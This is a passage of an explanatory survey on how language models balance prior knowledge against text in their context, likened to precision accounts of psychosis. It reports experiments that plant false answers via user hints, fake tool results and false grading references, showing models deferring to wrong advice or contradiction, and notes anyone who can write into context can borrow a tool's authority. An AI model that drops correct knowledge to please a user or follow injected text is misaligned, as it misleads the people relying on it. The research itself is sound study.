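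An ideal observer who trusted both pages equally would also resist 300 more than 45, because 300 was less likely beforehand. So a model's greater resistance to 300 need not reflect healthy suspicion of the page. We also can't tell from the rates in the table whether a model gave its prior too little weight or the page too much.

### Measuring the prior weight

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Sebastien Kawada and Manolis Kellis, September 2026) separates the two. They ran more than ten million trials on twelve open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families. In the main test, they gave nine of the models arithmetic problems such as 4 × 28 + 15, where the answer is 127 but a calculator reports 137.

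Kawada and Kellis record the probability that the model would write "Answer: 127", "Answer: 137" and so on for several other wrong numbers. They do this first without the calculator, then in separate runs where the calculator gives one of these numbers. The prior weight is again the slope of final log-odds against prior log-odds, here for the calculator's number over the right one.

Their law is the log-odds formula with one restriction, which is that the evidence acts only on the answer it proposes. In terms of probabilities,

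final probability ∝ (prior probability)^w × e^s

where w is the prior weight and s is the evidence shift, which is zero for every answer except the proposed one.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 60 percent to 127, 30 percent to 137 and 10 percent to 138, and the evidence shift is 2. With a prior weight of one, the model ends up 76 percent sure of 137 if the calculator proposes it, and 45 percent sure of 138 if the calculator proposes that instead. With a prior weight of 0.4, the figures are 79 and 67 percent. Lowering the prior weight therefore raises the model's confidence in 138, the implausible mistake, much more than its confidence in 137, the plausible one.

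The nine models had prior weights between 0.20 and 0.65. Odds of 99 to 1 in favour of an answer count as about 20 to 1 at a weight of 0.65 and as 2.5 to 1 at a weight of 0.20.

The evidence shifts were also large, ranging from 7 to 36 in a sample of 300 problems per model. A shift of 7 multiplies the odds by about 1,100, which would be reasonable for a source that is right 92 percent of the time and whose mistakes fall evenly across a hundred wrong numbers. A shift of 36 multiplies the odds by more than a quadrillion, which no unverified message could justify. At least some of these models therefore both underweighted their priors and overrated the evidence.

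The restriction holds only approximately, because a message that proposed one number also raised the probability of nearby numbers. The law therefore describes the odds of the proposed answer better than it describes the distribution over all answers.

The canonical account of psychosis predicts a prior weight below one in people with delusions. This comparison and those below are inferences, since none of these researchers tested patients. The models seem to fit the prediction better than real patients do, since the most deluded people in Baker and colleagues' beads experiment favoured the latest bead less than the other patients did.

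### Tools, users and familiar mistakes

The prior weight ranged from 0.30 to 0.85 when a user proposed the number, but from 0.00 to 0.44 when a tool result did. For Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, the weight was 0.60 when the number came from a user and zero when it came from a tool, so a tool's number overrode a strong prior as easily as a weak one.

The name of the tool had little effect, but the user's wording mattered. Models adopted a wrong number more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of 18 percentage points. Neither message proves that a calculator was used, so anyone who can write into the context can claim a calculator's authority, and anyone who can imitate a tool result can claim even more authority.

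Gemini changed its mind when it got the news from the search tool, which fits this pattern, but the preference for tools doesn't always hold. On a task about DNA sequences, Llama-3.3-70B adopted wrong answers less often from tools than from users.

Kawada and Kellis also looked at the mistakes a model tends to make by itself. They sampled 48 unaided answers to each problem and proposed the most common wrong one to the model. For comparison, they proposed answers that were wrong by a similar amount but that the model had never produced. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own most common wrong answer 65 percent of the time and the others 6 percent of the time.

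On most of these problems, the model already favoured its most likely wrong answer over the right one before it read any message. If it repeats that error after reading it in a document, the document has matched its existing answer rather than overridden correct knowledge. Tests that plant arbitrary errors miss these cases, which may be common in practice because systems trained on similar text are likely to make similar mistakes.

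Models apply the prior weight again with every message. When Kawada and Kellis sent two messages, the second updated the beliefs left by the first. A second source that agreed with the first therefore added less than the first had, and when the two sources differed, the later one had more influence. Most models largely ignored an exact repeat, whereas circular inference, the double-counting account of psychosis, predicts that a repeat is counted again as new evidence.

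### How reliable does a source have to be?

Giving models a wrong number close to the correct answer helped on problems they almost never solved, raising the rate of correct answers from 0.4 to 15.6 percent. On problems they always solved unaided, such a number lowered the rate from 100 to 41 percent.

Kawada and Kellis turn this into a threshold. Let G be the model's accuracy alone, H its accuracy after a correct proposal and L its accuracy after a wrong one. Consulting a source improves accuracy if the source is right more often than

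(G − L) / (H − L)

If a model scores 60 percent alone, 95 percent after correct proposals and 20 percent after wrong ones, the source of the proposals must be right at least 53 percent of the time to avoid lowering the model's accuracy. In all nine models this threshold rose steeply with the model's own ability, so no fixed rule about which sources to use was best for any of them. For five models the threshold exceeded 100 percent over some range of ability, so even correct proposals lowered accuracy there, whereas an ideal observer never loses by receiving information.

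Rejecting all help would still have been worse than always accepting it. With a source that is right 80 percent of the time and narrowly wrong otherwise, always consulting it was at most 9.5 percentage points worse than choosing case by case, while never consulting it was 18 to 35 points worse.

Kawada and Kellis also tested the law's predictions by fitting it without the narrowly wrong proposals and then using it to predict the thresholds for those proposals. The predictions were within 6 percentage points of the measured values in six of the nine models.

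The law predicts less well from one subject to another. Llama-3.3-70B had a prior weight of 0.64 in arithmetic and 0.17 in logic puzzles, and the twelve models' weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 across word problems, logic and physics. Most of the variation came from particular pairings of model and subject rather than from either alone. A model's weight in arithmetic could therefore be used to predict its answers to more arithmetic problems, but not how it would treat a physics result.

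### A professor, a friend and a dog

A second study, a month later, found that models barely underweighted their prior knowledge. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice exam questions to three small models, Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B. After each question they added a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (C). What do you think?", replacing the professor with "my friend" or "my dog" in other runs. The researchers chose the suggested option regardless of whether it was correct.

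The models reasoned at length before answering. One wrote, "So the user is probably not an expert, but their dog is." Guo and colleagues ran each question 200 to 500 times with and without each hint and counted how often the model chose the suggested option. They used 800 questions per model, selected so that the model's probability of choosing that option without a hint ranged from near zero to near one.

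On average, a given source moved the log-odds by nearly the same amount whatever probability the model had started with. For Qwen, the dog's hint raised the log-odds by 2.4, which multiplies the odds by 11. That takes an option from 10 to 55 percent, from 50 to 92 percent, or from 90 to 99 percent.

If the shift is constant, the prior weight is one. Guo and colleagues estimated this weight separately for each model and source and got nine values between 0.92 and 1.09, most of them statistically indistinguishable from one. They used only questions where the probability without a hint was between 10 and 90 percent, a range they chose after looking at the curves. Outside that range, a few hundred runs are too few to measure log-odds well.

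The hint also left the other options in roughly the same proportions to each other. A shift in the evidence for the suggested option alone accounted for 95 to 99 percent of the change in the models' answers.

Questions varied widely around the average, but in a predictable way. If the dog swayed a model on a question, the friend and the professor usually did too. Guo and colleagues could predict a model's response to one source from its responses to the other two, with an error about two thirds to three quarters smaller than if they had ignored the differences between questions.

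### What is a worthless hint worth?

A shift is too large or too small only in relation to how good the source is, so Guo and colleagues next told the models how good it was. The prompt described a predictor that names the correct option with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. Suppose it names D. It does so with probability r if D is correct, and with probability (1 − r)/3 if some other option is. The ideal shift is the logarithm of the ratio:

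log(3r / (1 − r))

At 25 percent accuracy the predictor is guessing, so the ideal shift is zero. Below 25 percent the ideal shift is negative, because an option is less likely to be right if the predictor picks it. The table compares the ideal shifts with the average shifts in Qwen and Gemma.

| Stated accuracy | Ideal observer | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.8 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 0.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
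| 50% | 1.1 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 5.7 | 4.3 | 1.9 |

Both models moved towards the named option at every stated accuracy, even zero percent, which rules that option out. Between 5 and 95 percent accuracy, the ideal shift rises by 5.9, but Qwen's rose by only 1.5 and Gemma's by 0.4. Gemma therefore treated a 95 percent accurate predictor much like a 5 percent accurate one, and gave the more accurate one far too little weight.

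The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much the models trusted the original hints. Qwen's response to the dog's hint would suit a source that is right 79 percent of the time on four-option questions. Its response to the professor's hint, a shift of 3.9, would suit a source that is right 94 percent of the time.

People also tend to overrate weak evidence and underrate strong evidence. But no evidence weight can explain a positive shift at 25 percent accuracy, where the evidence is zero. Perhaps the models didn't believe the description, or perhaps they tend to choose whatever option the prompt names, regardless of the evidence. Guo and colleagues show that rewarding a small artificial model for following hints can produce such a tendency.

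The models could move away from an option when a hint ruled it out. "A professor thinks the answer is not (C)" produced average shifts of −3.1 in Qwen and −1.5 in Gemma. But they failed to infer that an answer from a bad source was probably wrong. When the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the average shift was still slightly positive, at about 0.44 in both models. A warning not to rely on a retrieved passage reduced its influence but left shifts of 1.0 to 2.1.

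These models give their prior a normal weight but overrate the evidence, so they resemble the other half of the canonical account, in which sensory evidence is too precise. They behave like the driver who trusts an oversensitive warning light, except that someone has told them the light is broken. They are a poor match for an established delusion, because Qwen and Gemma discounted their sources too little, while someone with such a delusion can distrust a doctor so much that the doctor's denial strengthens it.

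### Why do the two prior weights differ?

Part of the gap disappears when the comparison is limited to text from the user, which is fairer because all of Guo and colleagues' hints came in the user's message. For user sentences, Kawada and Kellis found prior weights of 0.30 to 0.85. The highest, from Llama-3.3-70B, is not far below 0.92, the lowest weight Guo and colleagues found.

Model size makes the rest of the difference harder to explain. Guo's models have between 2 and 4 billion parameters, whereas those in the arithmetic test have about 4 to 70 billion. Within the Llama and Qwen families, Kawada and Kellis generally found higher prior weights in larger models, and Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models rely more on memory. Guo's small models should therefore have had lower weights, but their weights were higher. The Gemma 4 family appears in both studies, and the smaller E2B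 had a weight of 0.92 to 0.93, compared with 0.60 for E4B with user sentences.

Reasoning is a more plausible explanation. Kawada and Kellis measured the answer a model was about to give immediately, while Guo's models worked through the question first. Working out the answer again after reading a hint gives a model's own knowledge another chance to affect the answer. Kawada and Kellis found some support for this in a separate set of physics and biology problems, where they let models write up to 4,096 tokens before answering. Ten of the twelve models typically used 33 tokens or fewer. Gemma-4-31B used more, and it adopted wrong proposals 45 percent of the time when its working was shortest and 21 percent when it was longest. However, these figures measure how often it followed the proposals, not its prior weight.

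The tasks also cover different ranges of belief. Probabilities between 10 and 90 percent correspond to log-odds between −2.2 and 2.2. An arithmetic problem has no list of options, and the gap between two candidate numbers can easily reach ten units of log-odds. Kawada and Kellis found their plots almost straight, but the slight curvature they allow for could change the slope by 0.4 over ten units, so the two studies might be measuring different parts of the same curve.

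The arithmetic test may also make some sensible reasoning look like a low prior weight. The model in the earlier example gives 127, 137 and 138 probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. It might think that the source is right 90 percent of the time and makes the same mistakes as the model would, so that when the answer is 127, the source's errors are 137 three times out of four and 138 once. A report of 137 then favours 137 over 127 by 12 to 1, and a report of 138 favours 138 over 127 by 36 to 1, because the source is less likely to report 138 by mistake. After combining either report with its prior, the model favours the reported number over 127 by 6 to 1, so the plot would have a slope of zero even though the model follows Bayes' rule.

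Kawada and Kellis include a source's pattern of errors in their theory, but their estimate of the prior weight assumes the ideal shift is the same for every proposal. If a model treats human-like slips as likely from a user, its prior weight could therefore be higher than estimated. This distortion can't fully explain the results, however. It should be smaller for tools, since a calculator is less likely than a person to share a model's mistakes, yet tools had the lower weights.

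Finally, the measured prior may not be quite the one the model uses. Kawada and Kellis take it from a prompt with no message in it, and a different prompt can change a model's beliefs for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Random mismatches between the two priors flatten a slope. The effect of prompt wording can be large. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the model and the false statement the same but replaced the question "What is the capital of Poland?" with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of Poland is". In Qwen3-14B, this kind of change shifted the share of remembered answers by 95 percentage points.

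Running Guo's questions through Kawada and Kellis's procedure, with and without reasoning, would settle much of this. For now, neither number describes language models in general. Both also come from open models much weaker than the best current ones, because the methods need either the model's internal probabilities or hundreds of runs per question.

### The wording of a belief

Du and colleagues (2024) found that a model's choice between context and memory depends on how prominent the subject was in its training text and on how certain the context sounds. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) extended this to 19 ways of expressing a belief. They wrote a false version of each of 3,462 facts and expressed it in all 19 ways. They asked each model two yes-or-no questions, one about the true answer and one about the false one, and kept only the facts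 that the model knew beforehand.

On average across 16 models, the most persuasive forms included commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), formal language, appeals to authority, emotional appeals and sentences addressed to a small child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London"). Hedged claims, questions and reports of someone else's belief ("My brother believes...") were less persuasive.

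Some of these differences are reasonable. An authority is more likely to be right than somebody's brother, and "might be" signals doubt. But talking to a model as if it were a child adds no evidence. "Suppose London is the capital of France" was also among the persuasive forms, and a model that then gives the false answer may only be going along with the supposition. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show whether the model was persuaded or was only supposing.

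The closest parallel to the tone effects is in healthy people, who reported more confidence when experimenters had led them to expect stronger signals. This vulnerability is common and doesn't distinguish patients from other people.

Du and colleagues also found that larger Llama and Gemma models followed false statements less often than smaller ones. Instruction-tuned models, which have had the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, usually followed them less often than untuned models, but the tuned version of Qwen3-8B followed them 18 percentage points more often than the untuned version.

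### Judges that overrule the answer key

The opposite failure appears when a model grades answers. Developers often use language models to mark other models' work against a reference answer, and the judge only has to decide whether the two agree. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference with a wrong answer and asked thirteen judge models to grade against it. For each question, a judge saw one response that matched the reference and one that didn't.

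On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 percent with the true reference to 77 percent with a plausible false one, and to 49.8 percent with an unrelated one of the same type, such as a different person's name. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four question sets, so the problem is much smaller in at least one newer model.

GPT-4o, which scored 49.8 percent, probably still used the reference but required a response to be true as well as to match it. A judge that ignored the reference and relied on its own knowledge would score zero, because it would reject the false response that matched and accept the true one that didn't. A judge that rejected everything would score 50 percent, and requiring both truth and a match would lead it to do so. Lee and colleagues report that judges most often erred by rejecting responses that matched the false reference.

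Several results point to the judges' own knowledge as the cause. Accuracy hardly changed when the replacement was the answer the judge already believed. The judges also followed false references more readily on questions about fast-changing facts than on those about stable ones, which is sensible because fast-changing facts go out of date.

Reasoning didn't reliably help. The version of Qwen3-30B with built-in reasoning lost 14 percentage points on the science questions, compared with 49 for the version without. But GPT-4o's loss on those questions grew from 49 to 66 points when it was asked to reason step by step. A loss that large means GPT-4o also accepted some responses that contradicted the reference.

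Of these results, this one looks most like a fixed delusion. The judge keeps a belief despite text that should settle the matter, as the strong-prior accounts predict. The match is imperfect because the reference isn't evidence about the world. The instructions make it the standard for marking, so the judge could believe the reference is false and still grade correctly. A judge that fails may have an overweighted prior, or it may be judging whether the response is true instead of whether it matches the reference.

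In Wu and colleagues' test, GPT-4o also abandoned its own correct answer in favor of a wrong document 61 percent of the time. A single prior weight that was too high or too low could not easily produce both results.

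## Why can one model be both stubborn and easily swayed?

GPT-4o deferred to documents but overruled answer keys in tests with different instructions, so the contrast could come from the tasks. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) produced both tendencies in one experiment by changing whether a model could see its own earlier answer (*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*).

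### Hiding a model's own answer

In the main experiment, the researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities. Each question offered two latitudes, and Gemma chose correctly about three quarters of the time. The researchers measured its confidence by the probabilities it gave the two options, rescaled to match how often it was right.

The researchers then asked Gemma again, this time with advice attributed to another language model, whose stated accuracy ranged from 50 to 100 percent. They had invented this adviser, so they could make it agree with Gemma's original answer, oppose it or give no answer. In half of the conditions, Gemma could see its original answer in the conversation. In the others, the researchers replaced that answer with "xx".

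Averaged over the three kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 13.1 percent of cases when it could see that answer and in 32.5 percent when it could not. Opposing advice changed the answer 39 percent of the time when it was visible and 85 percent when it was hidden. No other kind of advice ever changed a visible answer.

Kumaran and colleagues also calculated how far an ideal observer with the same initial confidence would have moved. With the answer hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it would have moved the ideal observer's, while agreeing advice moved it 1.095 times as far. The table compares Gemma 3 12B with three other models, but it has no ratios for o1-preview because OpenAI did not give outsiders the probabilities needed to calculate them.

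| Model | Changed hidden answer after opposing advice | Changed visible answer after opposing advice | Confidence change relative to ideal, opposing advice | Confidence change relative to ideal, agreeing advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 39% | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 39% | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 84% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 82% | 36% | – | – |

These figures come from the July 2025 preprint. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2026 as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*.

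GPT-4o shows the two tendencies most clearly. When it could see its answer and the adviser gave no answer, it changed its own 0.7 percent of the time. When the adviser disagreed, GPT-4o changed its answer 84 percent of the time, almost as often as when its answer was hidden. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, did not follow the advice at all. All five models date from early 2025 or before, so current models may behave differently.

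With two options, an ideal observer should switch only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. If it is 75 percent sure, it should resist an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time and follow one who is right 80 percent of the time. Gemma switched much too readily. When its answer was hidden, it switched half the time at 92 percent confidence if the adviser was 60 percent accurate, and at 96 percent confidence if the adviser was 70 percent accurate. Even when the adviser was 50 percent accurate, no better than a coin toss, Gemma switched half the time at 77 percent confidence. Above these confidence levels, it abruptly became unlikely to switch.

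### Why one weight is not enough

Prior weight alone cannot explain how Gemma differed from an ideal observer. With no advice, seeing its own answer left Gemma's confidence 21 percentage points too high on average. An error of that size, such as a rise from 75 to 96 percent, would need a prior weight of about 2.9. But a reasoner with that weight would still be 86 percent sure of its answer after an adviser with 80 percent accuracy disagreed, and would switch only if the adviser were more than 96 percent accurate. Gemma switched more often than such a reasoner would. After the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer, opposing advice still moved Gemma's confidence twice as far as it should have.

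Gemma's confidence rose when its own answer was visible. A prior weight below one would explain why Gemma gave way so easily, but it would also have lowered that confidence. When Gemma was asked the question a second time with no visible answer and no advice, its average confidence hardly changed, so the repetition didn't cause the rise.

So Gemma has at least two biases. It favours an answer that it can see it has already given, and it reacts too strongly to advice. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model with both biases to Gemma's responses on four-option factual questions. They estimated that the first bias adds 1.35 to the log-odds of the original answer, which multiplies its odds by nearly four. A version with separate weights for agreeing and opposing advice predicted Gemma's responses much better than a version with one weight for both, although it had other extra parameters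 too. Once fitted to the factual questions, it also closely predicted Gemma's responses to maths problems. A precision weighting account needs to pass this kind of test, although this one covers only one model.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models are especially sensitive to contradiction. They argue that simple *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to defer to other people's opinions, doesn't explain this, since a sycophantic model should also overreact to agreement. The asymmetry may be smaller than it looks, because the ratios compare changes in probability, and a confidence of 90 percent can rise by only ten percentage points.

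A hypothetical reasoner gives its prior a weight of 0.76 and evidence a weight of 1.6, and treats agreement and disagreement exactly alike. It starts 90 percent sure and hears from an adviser who is 80 percent accurate. Agreement raises its confidence to 98.0 percent instead of the correct 97.3 percent, which is 1.1 times the correct change. Disagreement lowers its confidence to 37 percent instead of the correct 69 percent, which is 2.6 times the correct change. These ratios almost exactly match Gemma's. If the reasoner starts 75 percent sure, the same weights give ratios of 1.2 and 1.7, so the percentage scale probably doesn't account for the whole difference between Gemma's ratios. Comparing the shifts in log-odds would show how much of the difference comes from Gemma treating agreement and disagreement differently.

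Gemma's response to the adviser with 50 percent accuracy can't come from the weights either, because the advice, like the worthless hints in Guo and colleagues' test, contains no evidence to weigh.

### When a model's own answer counts as evidence

Showing Gemma its own earlier answer should add almost no new information, because Gemma produced that answer from the same question and knowledge. Kumaran and colleagues ran three more experiments to find out why showing the answer has such an effect.

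On an easy task, Gemma checked the visible answer against the question rather than simply copying it. The researchers asked which of two numbers was even, which Gemma could always answer, and replaced its answer in the conversation with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the wrong answer 74.5 percent of the time and its own correct answers 8.8 percent of the time. It may still copy some answers when the question is harder to check.

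To test another possible explanation, that text in the context outweighs knowledge in the weights, the researchers invented cities and put all of their latitudes in the prompt, so Gemma needed no knowledge from its weights. The effect was about as large as before. Gemma changed 17 percent of visible answers and 33 percent of hidden ones.

In the last experiment, the prompt said that the visible answer came from another language model of similar size. The effect disappeared, and Gemma changed 33 percent of visible answers and 31 percent of hidden ones. An ideal observer would give more weight to another model's answer than to its own, because its own only repeats what it already knows and the other adds at least some information. Claude 1.2 behaved similarly in the slot machine tasks, where its bias towards evidence for its choices disappeared once the prompt attributed those choices to someone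 else.

This looks a lot like circular inference, except that the loop runs through the conversation instead of through connections in the brain. But models don't count everything twice, since most of those Kawada and Kellis tested largely ignored repeated messages.

Healthy people also have this bias, so it isn't a sign of psychosis. In a 2007 experiment that Kumaran and colleagues describe, people chose between two directions for a field of moving dots and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates were strongly biased towards the choice they had just made. Committing to a decision saves the effort of keeping every alternative in mind, but it makes judgments somewhat less accurate.

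The same bias may have contributed to Gemini 3's refusal to accept the date, though nobody has tested this explanation. Each denial stayed in the conversation, so it was part of the model's input when it answered Karpathy's next message.

### Weak and strong priors in the same patient

Researchers on psychosis face a similar puzzle, and they usually resolve it by proposing that priors are weak at low levels of the brain's hierarchy and strong at high levels. *A continuum hypothesis of psychotomimetic rapid antidepressants* mentions another suggestion, that weak and strong priors relate differently to "state" symptoms, which come and go, and "trait" symptoms, which last. The two may also have separate biological causes. Theorists usually link weak priors to glutamate, but Haarsma and colleagues note that early theories attributing hallucinations to over-precise priors suggested a fault in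 the signalling of another neurotransmitter, acetylcholine.

Gemma's results support the general idea that one system can be both stubborn and easily swayed, and this evidence is cleaner than any from patients. Kumaran and colleagues kept the model, the question and the advice the same and changed only what was visible to the model. In psychosis research, the evidence for weak priors and the evidence for strong priors come mostly from different tasks and different groups of people.

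The experiment provides much less evidence about whether the compromise is correct, because nothing in it corresponds to low and high levels of a hierarchy. A record of its own decision made Gemma stubborn, and decisions aren't part of the compromise.

Hallucinated voices are a closer comparison, because they may also involve a failure to discount something the person produced. Sterzer and colleagues cite evidence that patients with more severe hallucinations are less able to dampen predictable sensations of touch. But if voices arise this way, patients hear their own inner speech as someone else's, whereas Gemma overrated its answer only when the prompt said the answer was its own.

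### The same answer, held more or less firmly

The form of the evidence can also make a model stubborn or easily swayed. Li and colleagues gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, information about a coin, either as a record (a written sequence of heads and tails) or as a summary (such as 21 heads and 43 tails). An ideal observer would treat a record and a summary of the same 64 tosses as the same evidence.

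The researchers asked for an estimate of the coin's bias, added 16 new tosses and asked again. They varied the proportion of heads in the old tosses and in the new ones, then measured how strongly the revised estimate followed each. Firmness, the number of new tosses that the old belief is worth, is

firmness = 16 × (effect of old proportion / effect of new proportion)

For an ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses, the effects are 64/82 and 16/82, so firmness is 64. (The denominator includes an extra two because the observer starts with no idea of the bias.) After a summary of 64 tosses, the largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, had effects of 0.23 and 0.42 when it estimated the number of heads in the next 100 tosses, so its firmness was about 9. Because firmness depends on the ratio of the two effects, it doesn't change if a model pulls all of its estimates towards 50 percent, which shrinks both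 effects by the same factor.

Li and colleagues also asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, which should give the same result. The table shows five of the nine models, and every entry should be 64.

| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
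| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Across all nine models, 64 tosses were worth 20 to 53 tosses when presented as a record and 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. Larger models did no better. The six models with up to 32 billion parameters were off by a factor of 2.1 on average, and the three largest by a factor of 2.5.

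Qwen3-32B revised its estimate too much after a record and too little after a summary of the same tosses, at least when it had to predict the next 100 tosses. Its first answer would not have revealed this. Li and colleagues tested six of the models with records and summaries that had led to nearly identical estimates of the next toss. They then gave the models the same 16 new tosses. In four models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In a fifth it moved less than half as far, and in Qwen3-32B it moved equally far in both cases.

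Even a line break made a difference. After a record of 64 tosses, Llama-3.1-8B ignored 16 new tosses if they continued on the same line. When the new tosses were on their own line, they affected its prediction of the next toss nearly twice as much as they should have.

How much weight Llama gave a source's claim about the coin depended on what it was asked to predict. When asked about the next 100 tosses, it did not move from the claimed figure at all in response to new evidence. When asked about only the next toss, it gave the claim as much weight as 54 observed tosses. Someone who asked only one of these questions would have called Llama either immovable or reasonably open to evidence, depending on which they chose.

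Some of the strongest commercial models do much better. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 66, whether the tosses were presented as records or summaries. GPT-6 Sol was close for records, at 67 to 72, but gave summaries the weight of only 39 to 49 tosses. Reasoning may partly explain Claude's result, since its reasoning mode can't be turned off. It probably doesn't explain Gemini's, because Gemini reasoned on only 5 percent of the prompts.

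### Looking the evidence up again

Li and colleagues propose that the open models don't store how much evidence they have seen. Each time a model answers, it rereads the text and estimates the coin's bias again, and how firmly it holds its belief depends on what it picks up from that reading. A summary may give it the proportion of heads without making it use the number of tosses. A different question may make it read different parts of the text.

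The researchers tested this by preventing Llama-3.1-8B from looking back at the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record after it had processed them. Firmness fell from 14 tosses to 4, and the prediction followed the record only a third as strongly as before. Any lasting trace of those tosses could still have affected the answer, so the drop shows that their influence depended on Llama looking back at them.

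When three of the open models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old and new counts, added them and answered from the total. They then gave the 64 tosses about the right weight, equivalent to 58 to 67 tosses, whether they had read a record or a summary. They relied on the written count even when it was wrong. In 183 cases, a miscount by Qwen3.8-27B would have changed its answer, and in 179 of those the answer matched the miscount.

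This works only when the model has something to count. When a source had only stated the coin's bias, the same three models handled the claim differently. Qwen3.8-27B usually ignored the source once it had new tosses. Qwen3-32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right. Qwen3.5-122B often averaged the claim with the tosses, weighting the claim by the source's stated accuracy. A news article that contradicts a model's training is more like the source's claim than a list of tosses, so reasoning may not fix the balance as well in a knowledge conflict.

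### Planting a belief without evidence

If a model's beliefs are firm because it can look up the supporting text again, a belief with no supporting text should be easy to change. Li and colleagues tested this by *steering*, or directly changing the model's internal activity. They measured the average difference in activity between records with 75 percent heads and records with 25 percent heads, then added that difference once, at the end of a 16-toss record.

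In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the planted belief changed the prediction of the next toss about as much as a real difference between records would have. But after 16 new tosses, at most 12 percent of that change remained in Llama and 24 percent in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42 and 43 percent for the effect of real records. The planted belief stayed in place when the researchers added a passage about a town library instead of the new tosses, so the new evidence removed it, not just the extra text.

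Qwen3.8-27B kept the planted belief. When the researchers changed the model's activity at 16 positions in the text, 40 percent of the effect survived the new tosses, compared with 29 percent for a real record. Three quarters of the model's layers carry a running internal state forward instead of looking back at earlier text, which might preserve a belief that no text supports. But the design may not be the reason, because the model is also newer and larger than the other two and was the only one with this design in the steering test.

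Li and colleagues also tried to induce firmness, using the difference in activity between long and short records, but this didn't work. In Llama, a record of 8 tosses was still worth 3 to 5, while a record of 64 was worth 17.

The planted beliefs in the two smaller models are close to the opposite of an established delusion, because they give way to the first evidence against them.

### Does high confidence show resistance?

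Xu and colleagues call a wrong answer a delusion if the model is more confident in it than in its average right answer. This measures the model's current confidence but doesn't show how firmly it would hold the answer when given new evidence.

The number of delusions also depends on how one measures confidence. Xu and colleagues used several methods, including the probability the model assigned to its answer, how often it repeated the answer over multiple attempts, and the percentage it gave when asked how confident it was. For Qwen2.5-7B on a set of trivia questions, delusions made up 8 to 31 percent of all answers, or 21 to 78 percent of errors, depending on the method. For the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, they made up 6 to 18 percent of all answers.

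Even a perfectly calibrated model would have delusions under this definition. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions with 95 percent confidence and 1,000 with 75 percent confidence, and is right at exactly those rates. Its average confidence in its right answers is 86 percent, so the 50 mistakes it made at 95 percent confidence count as delusions.

Xu and colleagues' reconsideration test doesn't show resistance to evidence either. They showed the model its previous answer, asked it to look for mistakes, and told it to reply "I insist" if it found none. The models insisted more often on their confident errors, but the test gave them no new evidence, and without any, an ideal observer has no reason to abandon the answer it thinks most likely. Seeing its own answer may also have made the model more confident, since that was enough to raise a model's confidence in an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues.

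The models were also less likely to answer "I don't know" to questions they had gotten wrong with high confidence than to those they had gotten wrong with less. When Llama-3.1-8B was allowed to give that answer, it did so for 4 percent of its confident errors and 19 percent of its less confident ones. A model should give that answer less often when it is more confident, but in these cases the confidence was misplaced.

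The retrieval test did supply evidence, and it reduced confident errors by 65 to 72 percent and other errors by 55 to 69 percent. If confident errors resisted correction, they should have fallen less than the others, so this result doesn't support Xu and colleagues' claim that delusions persist despite counterevidence. The result isn't conclusive, because it compares totals before and after retrieval without following individual questions, and 20 passages may be strong enough evidence to overturn almost any belief.

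Confidence brings some resistance, as it should, in Gemma and in the models that Wu and colleagues tested. The sign of a delusion would be more resistance than the model's confidence justifies. To detect this, a researcher has to add evidence and measure the prior weight or the firmness of the belief.

High confidence may instead reflect a model's training data. Xu and colleagues trained a model on questions about invented entities, with some wrong answers mixed in. Confident errors increased faster when the wrong answers to a question agreed than when they varied. On trivia questions, models' confident errors were also more likely than their other errors to match another model's answer, which suggests that some came from mistakes common in training text. A model trained on many repetitions of a false claim can be confident in it even if it weighs its evidence correctly.

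## What inside a model and its training sets the balance?

Precision theorists treat precision as a physical gain on signals in the brain. A counterpart in a language model would have to vary with how reliable a piece of information is, and changing it would have to alter how much that information affects the answer.

### How text reaches an answer

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer has two main parts. *Attention* brings in information from earlier tokens through many separate units called heads. A *feed-forward network* then processes each token by itself, and seems to store much of the model's factual knowledge. Both parts add their results to the token's list, and the model uses the final list at the last token to predict the next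 one.

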